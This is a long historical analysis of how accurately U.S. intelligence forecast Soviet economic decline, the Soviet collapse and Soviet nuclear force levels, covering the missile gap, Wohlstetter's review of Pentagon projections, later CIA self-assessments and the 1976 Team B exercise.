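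In July 1977, the CIA's *Soviet Economic Problems and Prospects* forecast that Soviet growth would probably fall to between 2 and 3.5% a year in the 1980s. According to the 1985 NIE on Soviet domestic problems, as quoted in The National Interest, growth averaged 5.3% in the late 1960s, 3.7% in the early 1970s, 2.6% in the late 1970s and 2.3% from 1980 to 1984. Assuming no change from the early 1970s would have given a forecast of 3.7% for the early 1980s. Extending the decline between the late 1960s and early 1970s in a straight line would have given about 0.5%. The CIA's forecast was more accurate than either, although the CIA also supplied the figures for the outcome.

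In April 1977 the CIA also predicted, wrongly, that Soviet oil output would soon peak and then fall to between 8 and 10 million barrels a day by 1985. Output in 1985 was about 11.9 million barrels a day, nearly a fifth above the top of that range. The Soviet Union was already producing almost 11 million barrels a day in 1977, so a forecast of no change would have been closer. This error does not fit the critics' claim that the agency consistently overrated the Soviet economy. It also shows why defenders should not treat every gloomy sentence in the files as a sign of insight.

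### From strain to crisis

Analysts began to connect the slowdown with political trouble in the late 1970s. In an August 1979 paper on consumer frustration, they wrote that discontent could have "severe political consequences" in the longer run and that unrest would certainly grow if living standards stopped rising. They thought discontent would probably not threaten the stability of the state in the short run. In a December 1982 CIA paper, analysts listed ethnic tension, cynicism and falling morale, and identified the economic slowdown as the problem linking them. But they judged that the police, and a population used to hardship, should enable the regime to suppress open dissent.

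The agencies gave their joint view in *Domestic Stresses on the Soviet System*, an NIE from November 1985, eight months after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. They described serious and worsening problems in the country and rated the prospects for Gorbachev's strategy "mixed at best". But they wrote that "over the next five years, and for the foreseeable future", these problems would not challenge the political control that kept the Kremlin in power or threaten the economy with collapse.

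Berkowitz (2008), in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse*, defends this judgment. (Bruce Berkowitz is not the economist of the same surname on the House panel.) He points out that NIEs normally covered the next five years and that the collapse came just after that period. This defence holds for the breakup of the state in 1991, but the 1985 estimate also ruled out a challenge to political control, and by the CIA's own account that challenge came within the five years. In April 1989, less than three and a half years after the NIE, CIA analysts wrote that the Soviet Union was less stable than at any time since Stalin's great purge. They reported that citizens were organising groups whose demands challenged central authority.

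Between those dates the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis grew steadily more pessimistic about Gorbachev. In April 1986 its analysts still expected no fundamental challenge to the regime in the 1980s, but doubted that he could introduce reforms large enough to reverse the long decline. In 1987 they warned that the party might abruptly change course and remove him. In June 1988 they saw a good chance that he would cut Soviet forces unilaterally. Few others shared that view, but he announced such cuts that December. Also in June 1988, they wrongly expected a party conference to bring the decisive political confrontation.

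The April 1989 paper is the first in this series to warn clearly that the country might break up. It said the nationalist movements in the republics, "if unchecked, could threaten to tear the system apart". It described three possible outcomes over the next five years: Gorbachev might keep control and continue his reforms, conservatives might reverse them, or radicals might force him out. It did not say which was most likely or list the end of the Soviet Union as a separate outcome. By September the office predicted unrest for the foreseeable future whether or not Gorbachev survived, and rated his chances of overcoming his problems in the longer term "doubtful at best".

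In April 1991 George Kolt, the office's director, sent the White House a memo called *The Soviet Cauldron*. He wrote that economic crisis, demands for independence and anti-Communist forces were breaking down the Soviet empire and its system of government. He also reported that military, interior ministry and KGB leaders were preparing for a broad use of force, but he doubted that an attempt to restore dictatorship would succeed even in the short term. In May the office called the existing political system "doomed" and forecast a major shift of power to the republics within a year unless a traditionalist coup blocked it.

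Hardliners attempted a coup in August, it failed within days, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union no longer existed. The forecasts of that spring were right about the direction of events and the main danger, though some expected change to come more slowly than it did. Kolt had written that "pluralistic forces" would probably become dominant before the end of the decade even if a putsch succeeded, but they became dominant within months.

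President Bush received a last warning on the morning of 17 August, the day before the plotters moved. His daily intelligence brief reported a growing danger that hardliners would start large-scale violence, because the republics were about to sign a treaty that would give them more power. Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, handed him the brief and later described it as a clear warning from the CIA. Bush recalled having no specific information about what might happen or when. Berkowitz observes that the two men agreed on the facts but judged the warning differently.

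### The critics' case

Some of the critics' charges are wrong. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA officer, wrote in 1997 that the agency only began to report lower growth in the mid-1980s, but the 1964 announcement and the 1967 estimate show otherwise. Vladimir Kontorovich, an émigré economist, claimed that Western specialists had failed to diagnose even the continuing decline in growth, though Bergson was already calling the slowdown a "very familiar fact" in 1966.

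Martin Malia's criticism is harder to dismiss. He argued that Western social scientists had treated the Soviet Union as "just another" modern society, as viable as its capitalist rival. On this view, economists could measure the slowdown correctly and still misunderstand its significance. When a Western economy slows, the government usually changes its policies or loses an election, and the state survives. Soviet leaders had justified their rule and decades of sacrifice by promising prosperity, and they had no obvious way to reform the planning system without weakening the party. Someone who assumed the state would survive would therefore see the slowdown as a lasting problem, while Malia thought it could bring down the state.

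The record partly supports him. Analysts repeatedly expected Soviet leaders to "muddle through", at least for a while, and the 1985 NIE expressed more confidence in the Kremlin's control than in almost anything else. The CIA also gave little attention to some of the most alarming social evidence. Murray Feshbach and Christopher Davis, who worked outside the agency, reported that infant mortality had risen by more than 50% in the 1970s, and Feshbach linked falling male life expectancy to a "pandemic" of alcoholism. Economists who concentrated on steel, capital and labour could easily miss how badly Soviet society was doing.

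Senator Moynihan drew on Feshbach's findings in a 1979 article that asked whether Russia might "blow up". Trachtenberg notes that Moynihan's economic figures were very similar to those the CIA had published two years earlier, and may have come from them. Moynihan wrote that growth in the 1970s was barely half its earlier rate of more than 6% and that productivity gains were about zero. The CIA had estimated growth at 5.8% in the 1950s and 3.7% in the early 1970s, with productivity falling slightly. So he disagreed with the CIA less about the economy than about what its decline would lead to. He also thought a weakening Soviet Union might try to seize the Persian Gulf oil fields, so his forecast was only partly right.

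Stansfield Turner, who directed the CIA from 1977 to 1981, also criticised the agency. He wrote in 1991 that its official view of the Soviet crisis had "missed by a mile" and that he had never heard his analysts suggest that many Soviet citizens recognised a systemic economic problem. His own testimony contradicts the second claim. As director he told Congress that the outlook was bleak and that low growth might squeeze Soviet resources until "something has to give". At each of his four annual hearings, CIA witnesses also said that the Soviet leaders knew about their problems. Berkowitz finds that Moynihan relied on Turner's article for years as evidence of failure without quoting any intelligence assessments.

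But Turner also argued that the more perceptive analysts might have lost out when the agencies wrote their official judgments, and this is plausible. Even the National Interest article by Berkowitz and the intelligence scholar Jeffrey Richelson lends him some support. They report that the CIA doubted Gorbachev's ability to keep control more than the other agencies did, and that the Office of Soviet Analysis doubted it most. A president who read only the agreed estimates would have received a milder view than the specialists held.

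The defenders' best reply to Malia is that the collapse depended on decisions nobody had yet made. MacEachin, in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*, lists some ways events could have gone differently. Konstantin Chernenko might have lived longer, the party might have chosen the Moscow boss Viktor Grishin over Gorbachev, and the 1991 coup might have gone differently if elections had not already given Boris Yeltsin a position from which to resist it. Trachtenberg adds that China's experience shows how differently a Communist state could develop. An analyst who predicted in 1977 that the Soviet Union would be gone by 1992 would have been guessing, even though the prediction would have come true.

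This reply excuses the analysts for not predicting the collapse, but it also undermines the claim that they did, which the National Interest article makes in its subtitle, *The Soviet Collapse Was Predicted*. If the outcome was still open in 1985, nobody could have firmly predicted it then, and the estimate contained no such prediction. But that uncertainty does not excuse the analysts' confidence. Analysts who believed that much depended on one leader's choices could have given serious instability within five years at least a small chance instead of ruling it out.

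### Were the warnings central judgments?

Most of what defenders quote comes from a study by MacEachin, who ran the Office of Soviet Analysis from 1984 to March 1989 and still worked for the CIA when it published the study in 1996. He selected extracts from 36 documents. About half date from his years in charge, and five are his own testimony or memos. Only one of the 36, the 1985 estimate, is an NIE. Berkowitz began his career at the CIA, while Richelson was an outside researcher who obtained many of the documents through the Freedom of Information Act. Trachtenberg is an academic historian. Goodman and Turner had also worked at the CIA, so there are former employees on both sides.

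MacEachin answers the charge of selectivity by pointing to the number of documents, the 15 years they cover and the fact that about a third were never secret. This answer is convincing for the slowdown and its causes. The 1977 paper opened with the "serious strains" ahead, and Turner repeated the message to Congress every year. The judgment also reached the White House, where President Carter's August 1977 directive on national strategy stated that the Soviet Union faced major internal economic difficulties.

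The evidence that the CIA foresaw a political crisis is much weaker before 1989. MacEachin's extract from the 1985 NIE includes a sentence in which the agencies did not rule out a serious threat to the regime "at some unforeseeable future time". It leaves out their much firmer judgment that Soviet troubles would not challenge Kremlin control for the foreseeable future. Readers of the extract could think the agencies were warning of instability, when their main message was that it was not coming soon. MacEachin does print a similar reassurance from the CIA's paper of April 1986, but the omission affects the only formal estimate in his collection.

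Berkowitz quotes the reassuring passage in full but makes the 1989 warning sound stronger than it was. He calls the April 1989 paper an NIE, although his own footnote attributes it to a CIA directorate, so it did not carry the agreement of the other agencies. He also writes that by that spring the intelligence agencies considered the situation "essentially irretrievable". But the paper said there were too many unknowns to tell whether Gorbachev could control events, and the first of its three outcomes had him succeeding.

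Vague wording can also make a forecast look better than it was. MacEachin says that the CIA forecast Gorbachev's political shake-up of September 1988. In a paper he forwarded three days before the event, an analyst saw "a good chance" that Gorbachev would back down on some of his radical proposals, but also a good chance that his rivals would move against him or that he would strike first. She leaned towards a dramatic confrontation, a useful judgment that proved right, but almost any outcome that autumn would have matched some sentence in the paper.

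Whether the CIA "missed it" or "predicted it" therefore depends on whether "it" means the economic slowdown or the collapse, and on how far ahead the judgment was made. The 1985 NIE was wrong about the survival of the state. An official who used it to plan for the next ten years would have expected a poorer and more troubled Soviet Union, with the Communist Party still in charge. An official who wanted to know whether the Soviet economy could go on growing as before would have had a good answer by 1977 at the latest. The CIA gave useful warning that a breakup was possible two years ahead, and forecast it a few months ahead.

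Even the judgment about the economy did not always influence the agencies' other work. In April 1986 MacEachin's office objected to a forthcoming NIE on Soviet strategic forces. Its analysts calculated that even the lower of the two projected forces would require spending on new strategic weapons to grow by 11% a year, faster than during the build-up of the late 1960s and in a much weaker economy. They argued that such spending would ruin Gorbachev's plan to modernise industry unless he made large cuts in conventional forces. The final NIE did not include their dissent.

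## How accurate were the projections of Soviet nuclear forces?

The 1986 objection was about how many new missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would build. Reviewers can measure the agencies' errors on that subject better than on the economy or the collapse. A Soviet silo, the underground shaft that holds and launches a missile, took about a year and a half to build, and American satellite photographs showed the work in progress from 1961. Analysts could therefore compare the forces they had projected with those they later counted.

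The national intelligence estimates projected far too many Soviet intercontinental missiles around 1960 and too few in the mid-1960s. In the 1970s their totals were about right, partly because arms control agreements capped some numbers and partly by luck. From 1974 to 1986, they greatly overstated how fast the Soviet Union would replace its old weapons.

### The missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. Between October 1954 and March 1957 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have its first ICBMs in service in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the truth. Then the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. The historian Raymond Garthoff calls the agencies' reaction "somewhat panicked" in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.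 They changed the date to 1958 or 1959, and in December 1957 they estimated that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961, when it actually had four.

Journalists and politicians called the expected Soviet lead the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy warned of it in his 1960 presidential campaign. The projections came down slowly, and those from Air Force intelligence remained the highest.

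| Who made the projection, and when | Projected Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| NIE, December 1957 | up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| NIE, August 1960 | up to 700 by mid-1963 | 209 at most |
| Air Force, December 1960 | up to 950 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| NIE, June 1961 | up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| Air Force, June 1961 | up to 1,450 by mid-1966 | about 340 (October 1966) |
| Secretary of Defense, February 1962 | 350 to 650 by mid-1967 | about 570 |

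All but the last of these figures are the tops of ranges, so they make the errors look as large as possible. Army and Navy intelligence consistently projected fewer missiles than the CIA and came closer to the truth. In the June 1961 estimate, *NIE 11-8-61*, the Army, the Navy and the State Department each set out their own position.

The analysts had little direct evidence, and some of it supported opposite conclusions. In 1958 and 1959 the Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long period. The Air Force took this to mean that the missile worked and was already being deployed rapidly. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought it meant the missile had problems. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the Air Force's view by boasting that his factories would turn out missiles "like sausages". By the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had deployed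 only a handful of its bulky first ICBMs and was waiting for a better design.

Garthoff adds that analysts deliberately leaned towards the worst plausible case. They thought an estimate that was too low could lead to defeat, while one that was too high would only lead the United States to spend more on defense than it needed. This makes the projections harder to judge, because "up to 500" could be a forecast or a limit that the true number was very unlikely to exceed. As a forecast, it was very inaccurate. If it was a limit, it held, but it was too high to be useful. Officials given a single range had no way to know which was meant.

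The agencies also overestimated only the missiles that could reach America. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, pointed out that in the same years they greatly underestimated the shorter-range missiles that the Soviet Union was aiming mainly at Europe. By 1963, he calculated, the two errors were roughly equal in size. Judged only on the total number of Soviet missiles, the agencies would therefore have looked accurate, even though they were wrong about which continent the Soviet Union was arming against first.

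### The buildup of the 1960s

After satellites showed how few ICBMs the Soviet Union had, the agencies cut their projections. But by then it had nearly finished deploying its missiles aimed at Europe and had solved the technical problems of its early ICBMs. It had 209 ICBM launchers in 1965, about 340 in October 1966 and 720 a year later. By April 1972 it had 1,527, while the United States had 1,054.

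Few American officials had expected the Soviet Union to catch up with the United States, let alone overtake it. In the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), the agencies judged that Soviet leaders probably did not expect to achieve clear strategic superiority. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told an interviewer in April 1965 that he saw no sign that the Soviet Union was seeking a strategic nuclear force as large as the American one.

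Wohlstetter blamed this partly on the belief of many American strategists that about 200 missiles, enough to destroy an enemy's main cities, would deter any attack. They assumed that Soviet leaders agreed and would stop building at about that number. Even after the Soviet Union passed it, officials and outside advisers kept predicting an early end to the buildup. Between 1969 and 1972 they often took a pause in silo construction as a sign that the programme was "levelling off", although bad weather or the arrival of a new type of missile could also explain a pause.

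The officials were right that the Soviet buildup would slow. If the Soviet Union had kept adding 380 launchers a year, as it did between October 1966 and October 1967, it would have had about 2,400 by April 1972, well over 50 percent more than it did have. But the officials expected the slowdown too early, and in the meantime the Soviet Union built hundreds of missiles that they had not projected.

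The CIA history *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* concludes that analysts in the 1960s did not recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile numbers. It adds that they underestimated the number of ICBM launchers by about as much as analysts had overestimated it in the previous decade. But the later error was far smaller as a share of the force, and an error of 500 missiles matters less when the true number is 1,500 than when it is four.

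### Wohlstetter's 51 projections

Many critics of American military spending believed that officials regularly exaggerated future Soviet forces, that the United States built too many weapons in response, and that this drove an arms race. Wohlstetter wanted to test that belief. He went through the Posture Statements from 1962 to 1972, the annual reports in which the Secretary of Defense explained his programme to Congress, and collected every long-range projection of Soviet strategic missiles or bombers for dates up to mid-1972. He left out short-range projections that mostly assumed the Soviet Union would finish launchers it had already started, because they required little judgment.

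This gave him 51 projections, most of which the government had only recently declassified. He preferred them to the NIEs because they were precise and because the Secretary used them to justify American weapons. The Secretary had also assured Congress that the top of his range exceeded the highest figure in the NIEs.

| | ICBMs | Submarine missiles | Heavy bombers | Medium bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
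| Number of projections | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| Top of range above the actual number | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle of range above the actual number | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average middle of range, as % of the actual number | 67% | 74% | 91% | 77% |
| Average middle of range, as % of the actual increase | 33% | 47% | | |

Wohlstetter called the Secretary's projections "hardly a record of overestimation". In 49 of the 51 cases the Soviet Union deployed more than the middle of the projected range, and in 42 it deployed more than the top. It never deployed fewer than the bottom.

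The last row of the table is the most revealing because it excludes the part of each projection that analysts already knew. Suppose they can see 600 launchers, finished or under construction, and project 800 for five years later, but the actual number is 1,200. Their projection is 67% of the true total, but they predicted an increase of 200 when the real increase was 600, or only a third of it. On average, the Secretary's ICBM projections also predicted about a third of the actual increase. Wohlstetter also found no sign that the projections improved as evidence accumulated.

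The 51 projections provide less evidence than they seem to, because many covered the same missiles at slightly different dates. A single lasting assumption, that the Soviet Union would settle for a smaller force than the American one, could have produced a whole series of them.

The bomber projections were also too low, in this case because officials expected the Soviet Union to retire its old bombers, and it kept most of them. It had 200 heavy bombers at the end of 1962, 200 at the end of 1968 and 195 in April 1972. The middle of the Secretary's range was on average 9% too low, while a forecast of no change from 1962 would have been within 3% in both later years. For ICBMs, a no-change forecast would have been far less accurate than the officials' projections, because the force was growing so fast.

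Wohlstetter's result also depends on the period. The Posture Statements he used begin just after the missile gap, which he acknowledged was an overestimate, and he could not check any projection for a date after mid-1972. He showed convincingly that officials had underestimated the number of Soviet launchers for about a decade, but he thought that overall they sometimes guessed too high, sometimes too low and sometimes correctly.

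### The replies

Wohlstetter's articles started a long argument, which the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* recounts. *Foreign Policy* printed three early replies alongside his second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974).

Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, and Jeremy Stone, who ran the Federation of American Scientists, wrote the most critical response to Wohlstetter. They said that no serious analyst believed the United States "invariably" overestimated Soviet forces, and that Wohlstetter's only evidence that anyone did was one unsourced quotation. In their view, American analysts were slow to believe that the Soviet Union could invent a weapon, then too quick to assume it could mass-produce it, and finally surprised by how long production lasted. Wohlstetter had taken his evidence from the last of these stages.

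They also objected that he had counted missiles and bombers but ignored what the missiles could do. A missile with several warheads that can each hit a different target (a MIRV) is far more dangerous than a missile with one. In 1970 Melvin Laird, then Secretary of Defense, said the Soviet Union could have its first MIRVs by mid-1971 under the most ambitious programme he considered. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008), it first deployed them in 1974. So the officials who projected too few missiles also expected the missiles to improve too soon. Halperin and Stone noted that the government had declassified only the numbers of missiles and bombers, and they had requested the rest of the estimates under the Freedom of Information Act.

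Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence, gave another example of exaggeration. He recalled that at one point in the early 1960s, analysts expected the Soviet Union to deploy about 2,000 long-range and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range interceptors against American missiles. By 1974, it had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones.

If his explanation is right, the estimate was wrong partly because the United States acted on it, which makes the error difficult to judge. The United States had put several warheads on each of its new missiles partly to get past the expected defences. He thought Soviet planners then decided that the defences would not work against so many warheads, and so did not build them.

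The columnist Joseph Alsop, who said he had invented the phrase "missile gap", defended preparing for the worst. He reported that about 30% of the intelligence officers involved still feared a gap in October 1960, so he compared doing nothing to playing Russian roulette with three of ten chambers loaded. But the share of experts who believe something is not the probability that it is true. These officers all worked from the same thin evidence, and one more spy plane flight could have cut the share from 30% to zero without any change in the Soviet Union. Alsop was right more generally that a government may reasonably prepare for an event its analysts consider unlikely, though it does not need an inflated forecast to justify doing so.

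An essay in The New York Review of Books claimed that Soviet forces had seldom turned out larger than the official worst case, and gave missile defences as an example. This was correct for missile defences, but the missiles and bombers that Wohlstetter counted exceeded the official high figure in more than four cases out of five. Neither side could settle the argument by adding more examples from the weapons that suited it.

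### The review of February 1976

In February 1976 Robert Hewitt, John Ashton and John Milligan completed an internal review of the NIEs on Soviet strategic forces from 1966 to 1975. Garthoff included its conclusions in his selection of declassified documents.

The reviewers found that the agencies had a good record of detecting new weapons. Analysts usually worked out a new missile's purpose and main features soon after the Soviet Union began testing it and well before it entered service. They could do this partly because weapons took a decade or more to go from early development to service, according to a 1981 CIA paper, and much of the testing happened where American radar and satellites could observe it. The exceptions included the SS-N-8, a submarine missile that analysts thought could fly about 3,100 nautical miles, or 3,500 at most, until it flew 4,200 in late 1972.

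The agencies did much worse at projecting how many missiles the Soviet Union would build in the 1960s, and their estimates were too low. The reviewers thought that analysts had overstated the difficulty of catching up with the United States and given too little weight to Soviet political, institutional and military pressure to keep building. One likely reason was that analysts doubted a force much larger than the American one would have any real military use. They overestimated how widely the Soviet Union would deploy missile defences, expecting it to protect other important targets as well as Moscow, because it had often deployed expensive defences despite their serious weaknesses.

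The record on the quality of future weapons was mixed. The analysts foresaw that the Soviet Union would deploy MIRVs by the early or middle 1970s and give its submarines longer-range missiles, but they expected high accuracy too soon. They did not foresee that Soviet engineers would fit much larger missiles into silos of the same width, an important failure because larger missiles can carry more warheads. The subject had come up in arms control work, but nobody anticipated how the engineers would do it.

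Hewitt and his colleagues were more cautious in judging what the estimates said about Soviet motives. They wrote that it was probably impossible to give an assessment that would "satisfy everyone", but they still concluded that the estimates of the mid and late 1960s had not conveyed how determined the Soviet Union was to build a large force that could fight a nuclear war. They also thought that the 1972 estimate had overstated Soviet interest in a stable relationship with the United States. They were comparing these old opinions with the opinions of 1976, which might also have been wrong, whereas they could check the silo projections against a count. Later in 1976, a panel of outside critics called Team B judged the same series of estimates much more harshly. *From the Archive* (2025) reprints part of the panel's report.

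The reviewers saw no obvious problem with the most recent projections of force size. They attributed this to the 1972 arms control agreements, which had limited some categories of weapon, and to a change in 1970, when the agencies stopped giving a single range and started describing several alternative Soviet forces, each with its own assumptions. The 1970 change gave officials more information, but it made the estimates harder to prove wrong unless the analysts said how probable each force was.

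### Why the totals became more accurate

By April 1989 the CIA's analysts could check many more of the old projections, and they did so in *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces* (SOV 89-10031), which Garthoff's selection also includes in summary. The Office of Soviet Analysis, which produced the review, had objected to the projections in 1986, so it had some interest in showing that they were too high.

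They found that in the 1970s the agencies had accurately projected the number of Soviet delivery vehicles, the missiles and bombers that can carry nuclear weapons to distant targets. They attributed much of this accuracy to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969. By 1971, the year before the first agreements, the analysts were basing their projections on the ceiling on delivery vehicles and assuming that the Soviet Union would respect it.

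A hypothetical example shows why treaty limits helped analysts so much. A state has 1,900 delivery vehicles, and without a treaty its rival's analysts might reasonably expect it to have anywhere from 1,700 to 3,000 in ten years. The state then agrees to a limit of 2,000. Analysts who expect it to build up to the limit and no further will project about 2,000, and they will probably be right. But anyone who had read the treaty could have made the same projection. The analysts deserve credit for correctly judging that the state would comply, but very little for the number. A fair test would measure whether their projection was more accurate than the treaty limit itself.

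Warheads were harder to project, because a limit on missiles does not by itself limit how many warheads each missile carries. The agencies began including total numbers of weapons in their projections in 1970, and the actual number fell between the high and low projections in every estimate from 1970 to 1977. The reviewers found that the projections from the early 1970s succeeded because analysts had correctly estimated how many warheads each new ICBM would carry and how fast the Soviet Union would deploy these missiles.

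The mid-1970s estimates projected a roughly correct total by luck, because two errors nearly cancelled out. They projected only about half as many warheads on submarine missiles as the Soviet Union actually put on them, which made the total too low. They also projected that the Soviet Union would deploy new missiles with several warheads much faster than it did, which made the total too high.

For example, analysts might project that a state will deploy 60 new missiles with 3 warheads each, or 180 warheads in total. If the state instead deploys 30 missiles with 6 warheads each, a reviewer who checks only the total will judge the projection accurate, although the analysts were wrong about both the number of missiles and the number of warheads on each. If the state is merely late and later builds the other 30 missiles, it will have 360 warheads. Analysts who took the accurate total as proof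 that they understood the programme would not expect this increase.

A range can also contain the right answer because it is wide. Podvig cites intelligence projections of as many as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had caught up with the American ICBM force of about 2,200 warheads and was adding about 500 a year. At that rate it would have had roughly 7,000 ten years later, half the highest projection. Policymakers would have prepared for a very different Soviet Union depending on which end of such a range they planned for.

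### Too many new weapons, too soon

The 1989 reviewers found the largest and most persistent errors in projections of force modernization, the share of delivery vehicles that the Soviet Union would replace with new types. In 1975 the agencies projected that it would replace over 90% of them by 1985, but it replaced 56%. In a force of about 2,500 delivery vehicles, the CIA's 1981 estimate, that difference amounts to about 850 older missiles and bombers that analysts had expected the Soviet Union to replace.

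The agencies substantially overestimated modernization in every NIE on these forces published from 1974 to 1986. Every version of the projected force was too high, including the one that assumed a low level of Soviet effort. A low projection should sometimes turn out too low, so when even the lowest version is too high every time, the analysts have probably built the same mistaken assumption into all of them. In 1985 the agencies projected that the Soviet Union would replace nearly all its ICBMs within ten years. By early 1989, more than a third of the way through that period, it had replaced about 10%. It could still have caught up after 1989, so this shortfall was only a warning sign, but it was consistent with the other overestimates.

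Part of the error came from predicting that weapons would enter service earlier than they did. The reviewers looked at 17 weapon systems whose entry into service the agencies had predicted since 1970. The agencies predicted too early a date for ten, got six right and predicted too late a date for one. If early and late errors had been equally likely, a split at least as uneven as ten to one would happen by chance about once in 85 tries. That calculation treats the 17 predictions as independent, which they probably were not. The reviewers did not explain in their summary how close a date had to be to count as right, or how many years too early the ten predictions were.

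They gave three reasons why the predicted dates were too early. The analysts had misunderstood what the Soviet military wanted, some weapons had run into serious and expensive technical trouble, and the Soviet Union had slowed some programmes to stay within arms control limits. So the agreements that helped analysts predict the total number of weapons also contributed to their errors about when new ones would arrive.

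The rest of the error came from overestimating how fast the Soviet Union would deploy a weapon after it entered service. The analysts had used the rapid buildup of the late 1960s as their guide, and the Soviet Union never came near that rate again. They also sometimes expected a missile's successor very soon after the missile itself, and made room for it by projecting that the Soviet Union would rush the first missile into service and then quickly retire it.

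The agencies had therefore gone from underestimating Soviet forces to overestimating them. In the mid-1960s they had not expected a fast buildup, and after seeing one they expected another. Wohlstetter had warned in 1974 that it would be unfortunate to swing from understatement to the other extreme, and the long run of overestimates began with that year's NIE. His articles probably did not cause the overestimates, because the analysts had already seen the Soviet Union build more than a thousand missiles that many of them had not expected.

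The reviewers did not compare the projections with a simple baseline. In 1975, assuming that the Soviet Union would replace about half its force every ten years would have given much more accurate projections than the agencies made, but the agencies had no particular reason to choose that rate then. By the early 1980s, they could have measured how much of the force the Soviet Union had replaced since 1974 and asked why they still expected replacement to go so much faster.

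### Comparing each projection with the last ten years

The reviewers recommended defining the high and low projections by particular events. Until then, a low projection had meant a Soviet Union that tried less hard. They wanted it to mean, for example, a Soviet Union in economic trouble or under a new leader, so that officials could tell which projection was becoming more likely. They also wanted analysts to reconsider regularly how much each influence on Soviet forces mattered, and acknowledged that the agencies had given too little weight to economic difficulty, as the office had complained in 1986. Finally, they proposed continuing to develop new measures of the force, since the rate of modernization might matter less if the Soviet Union began to put other kinds of weapon on its missiles.

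The recommendation the reviewers considered simplest was to check past projections as part of every annual estimate. They insisted that analysts compare the newest projection with all those of the previous ten years, because comparing it only with the previous year's could not show a trend. A one-year comparison could even hide a trend, if the analysts made a small correction every year and never asked why the corrections always went in the same direction.

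Suppose that in 1980 analysts expect a new missile to enter service in 1983. In 1981 they expect it in 1984, in 1982 they expect it in 1985, and in 1983 they expect it in 1986. Each estimate is a year later than the one before, and a failed test or a late factory could easily explain any one of these delays. But a reader who compares all four estimates will see that the missile has been three years away every time. The problem is then the analysts' method of estimating dates, which another one-year correction will not fix.

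The agencies had done something similar at the beginning. Garthoff notes that between 1946 and 1952 they repeatedly described the worst-case attack the Soviet Union might be able to make, usually a year and a half or two years later. As time passed, they moved the date later, so the projected attack remained as far away as before.

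## Was Team B right about the Soviet Union?

In 1976 the CIA gave a group of outside critics, called Team B, the same secret evidence its own analysts used and let them write a rival assessment of Soviet nuclear forces. Team B argued that the official estimates had understated both the Soviet buildup and the ambitions behind it. The critics were right about the buildup of the 1960s, and right that the agencies had thought too little about what Soviet leaders wanted. But Soviet records show that Team B pushed the estimates of missile accuracy further from the truth, and those records give little support to its belief that the Soviet Union was preparing to win a nuclear war.

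### How the exercise came about

The idea for Team B came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers that included the physicist Edward Teller. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recounts the episode in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). In August 1975 the board's chairman proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford because the board thought the NIEs were underestimating Soviet progress. William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, asked the board to examine an estimate already in preparation first. The board found weaknesses in it and repeated its proposal in April 1976. George Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed.

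Three panels took part, on Soviet air defence, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. "Team B" usually means the objectives panel, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its other members were the political scientist William Van Cleave, Thomas Wolfe of RAND, and two retired generals, Daniel Graham and John Vogt. Its five advisers included Paul Nitze, who had joined the debate over Wohlstetter's articles, and Paul Wolfowitz, then a government arms control official. The panel's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), which the CIA has since declassified, acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately chosen people who took "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The panel had at most twelve weeks to do the work.

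The panels and the official analysts mostly worked separately, then met formally three times to argue over their drafts. The Senate committee found that the two technical panels had a real exchange of views with the analysts, while the discussions of Soviet objectives were more heated and settled less. The agencies had sent fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents.

Details soon leaked, and in December 1976 the *New York Times* published the claim that Team B had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees", which the committee says was false. Later estimates did move towards the panel's view. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* quotes the NIE for 1977, in which the agencies described the Soviet goal as being able to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". Team B was probably only partly responsible for this shift, since its own members thought the estimates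 had already become more realistic in the previous two years.

### The panel's argument

Satellites could show analysts how many silos the Soviet Union was digging, but not why. Pipes and his colleagues thought the agencies had therefore concentrated on hardware and neglected its purpose. But nobody can project a force ten years ahead without some idea of what its owners want, and the panel argued that analysts had unknowingly assumed Soviet leaders reasoned as Americans would. It called this "mirror-imaging" and considered it perhaps the most serious flaw in the estimates.

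Most American officials thought a nuclear war would be suicidal for both sides, so nuclear weapons were useful only to deter one. If Soviet leaders agreed, they would build enough missiles to retaliate, then stop and spend the savings on consumers. The panel traced these expectations to America's history as a commercial society, which regards war as an interruption of normal life, and as a country between two oceans, which until recently had little reason to fear attack.

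The panel believed that Soviet leaders saw nuclear weapons as one means of coercion, alongside armies, trade and foreign Communist parties, and wanted superiority in all of them. It argued that they had been cautious only because they were weaker, and would take more risks as they grew stronger. The panel relied heavily on Soviet military writings and speeches, arguing that leaders who misled their own officials about their goals would throw the state into confusion. It concluded that within ten years the Soviet Union might expect to be strong enough to challenge the West directly, and that the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

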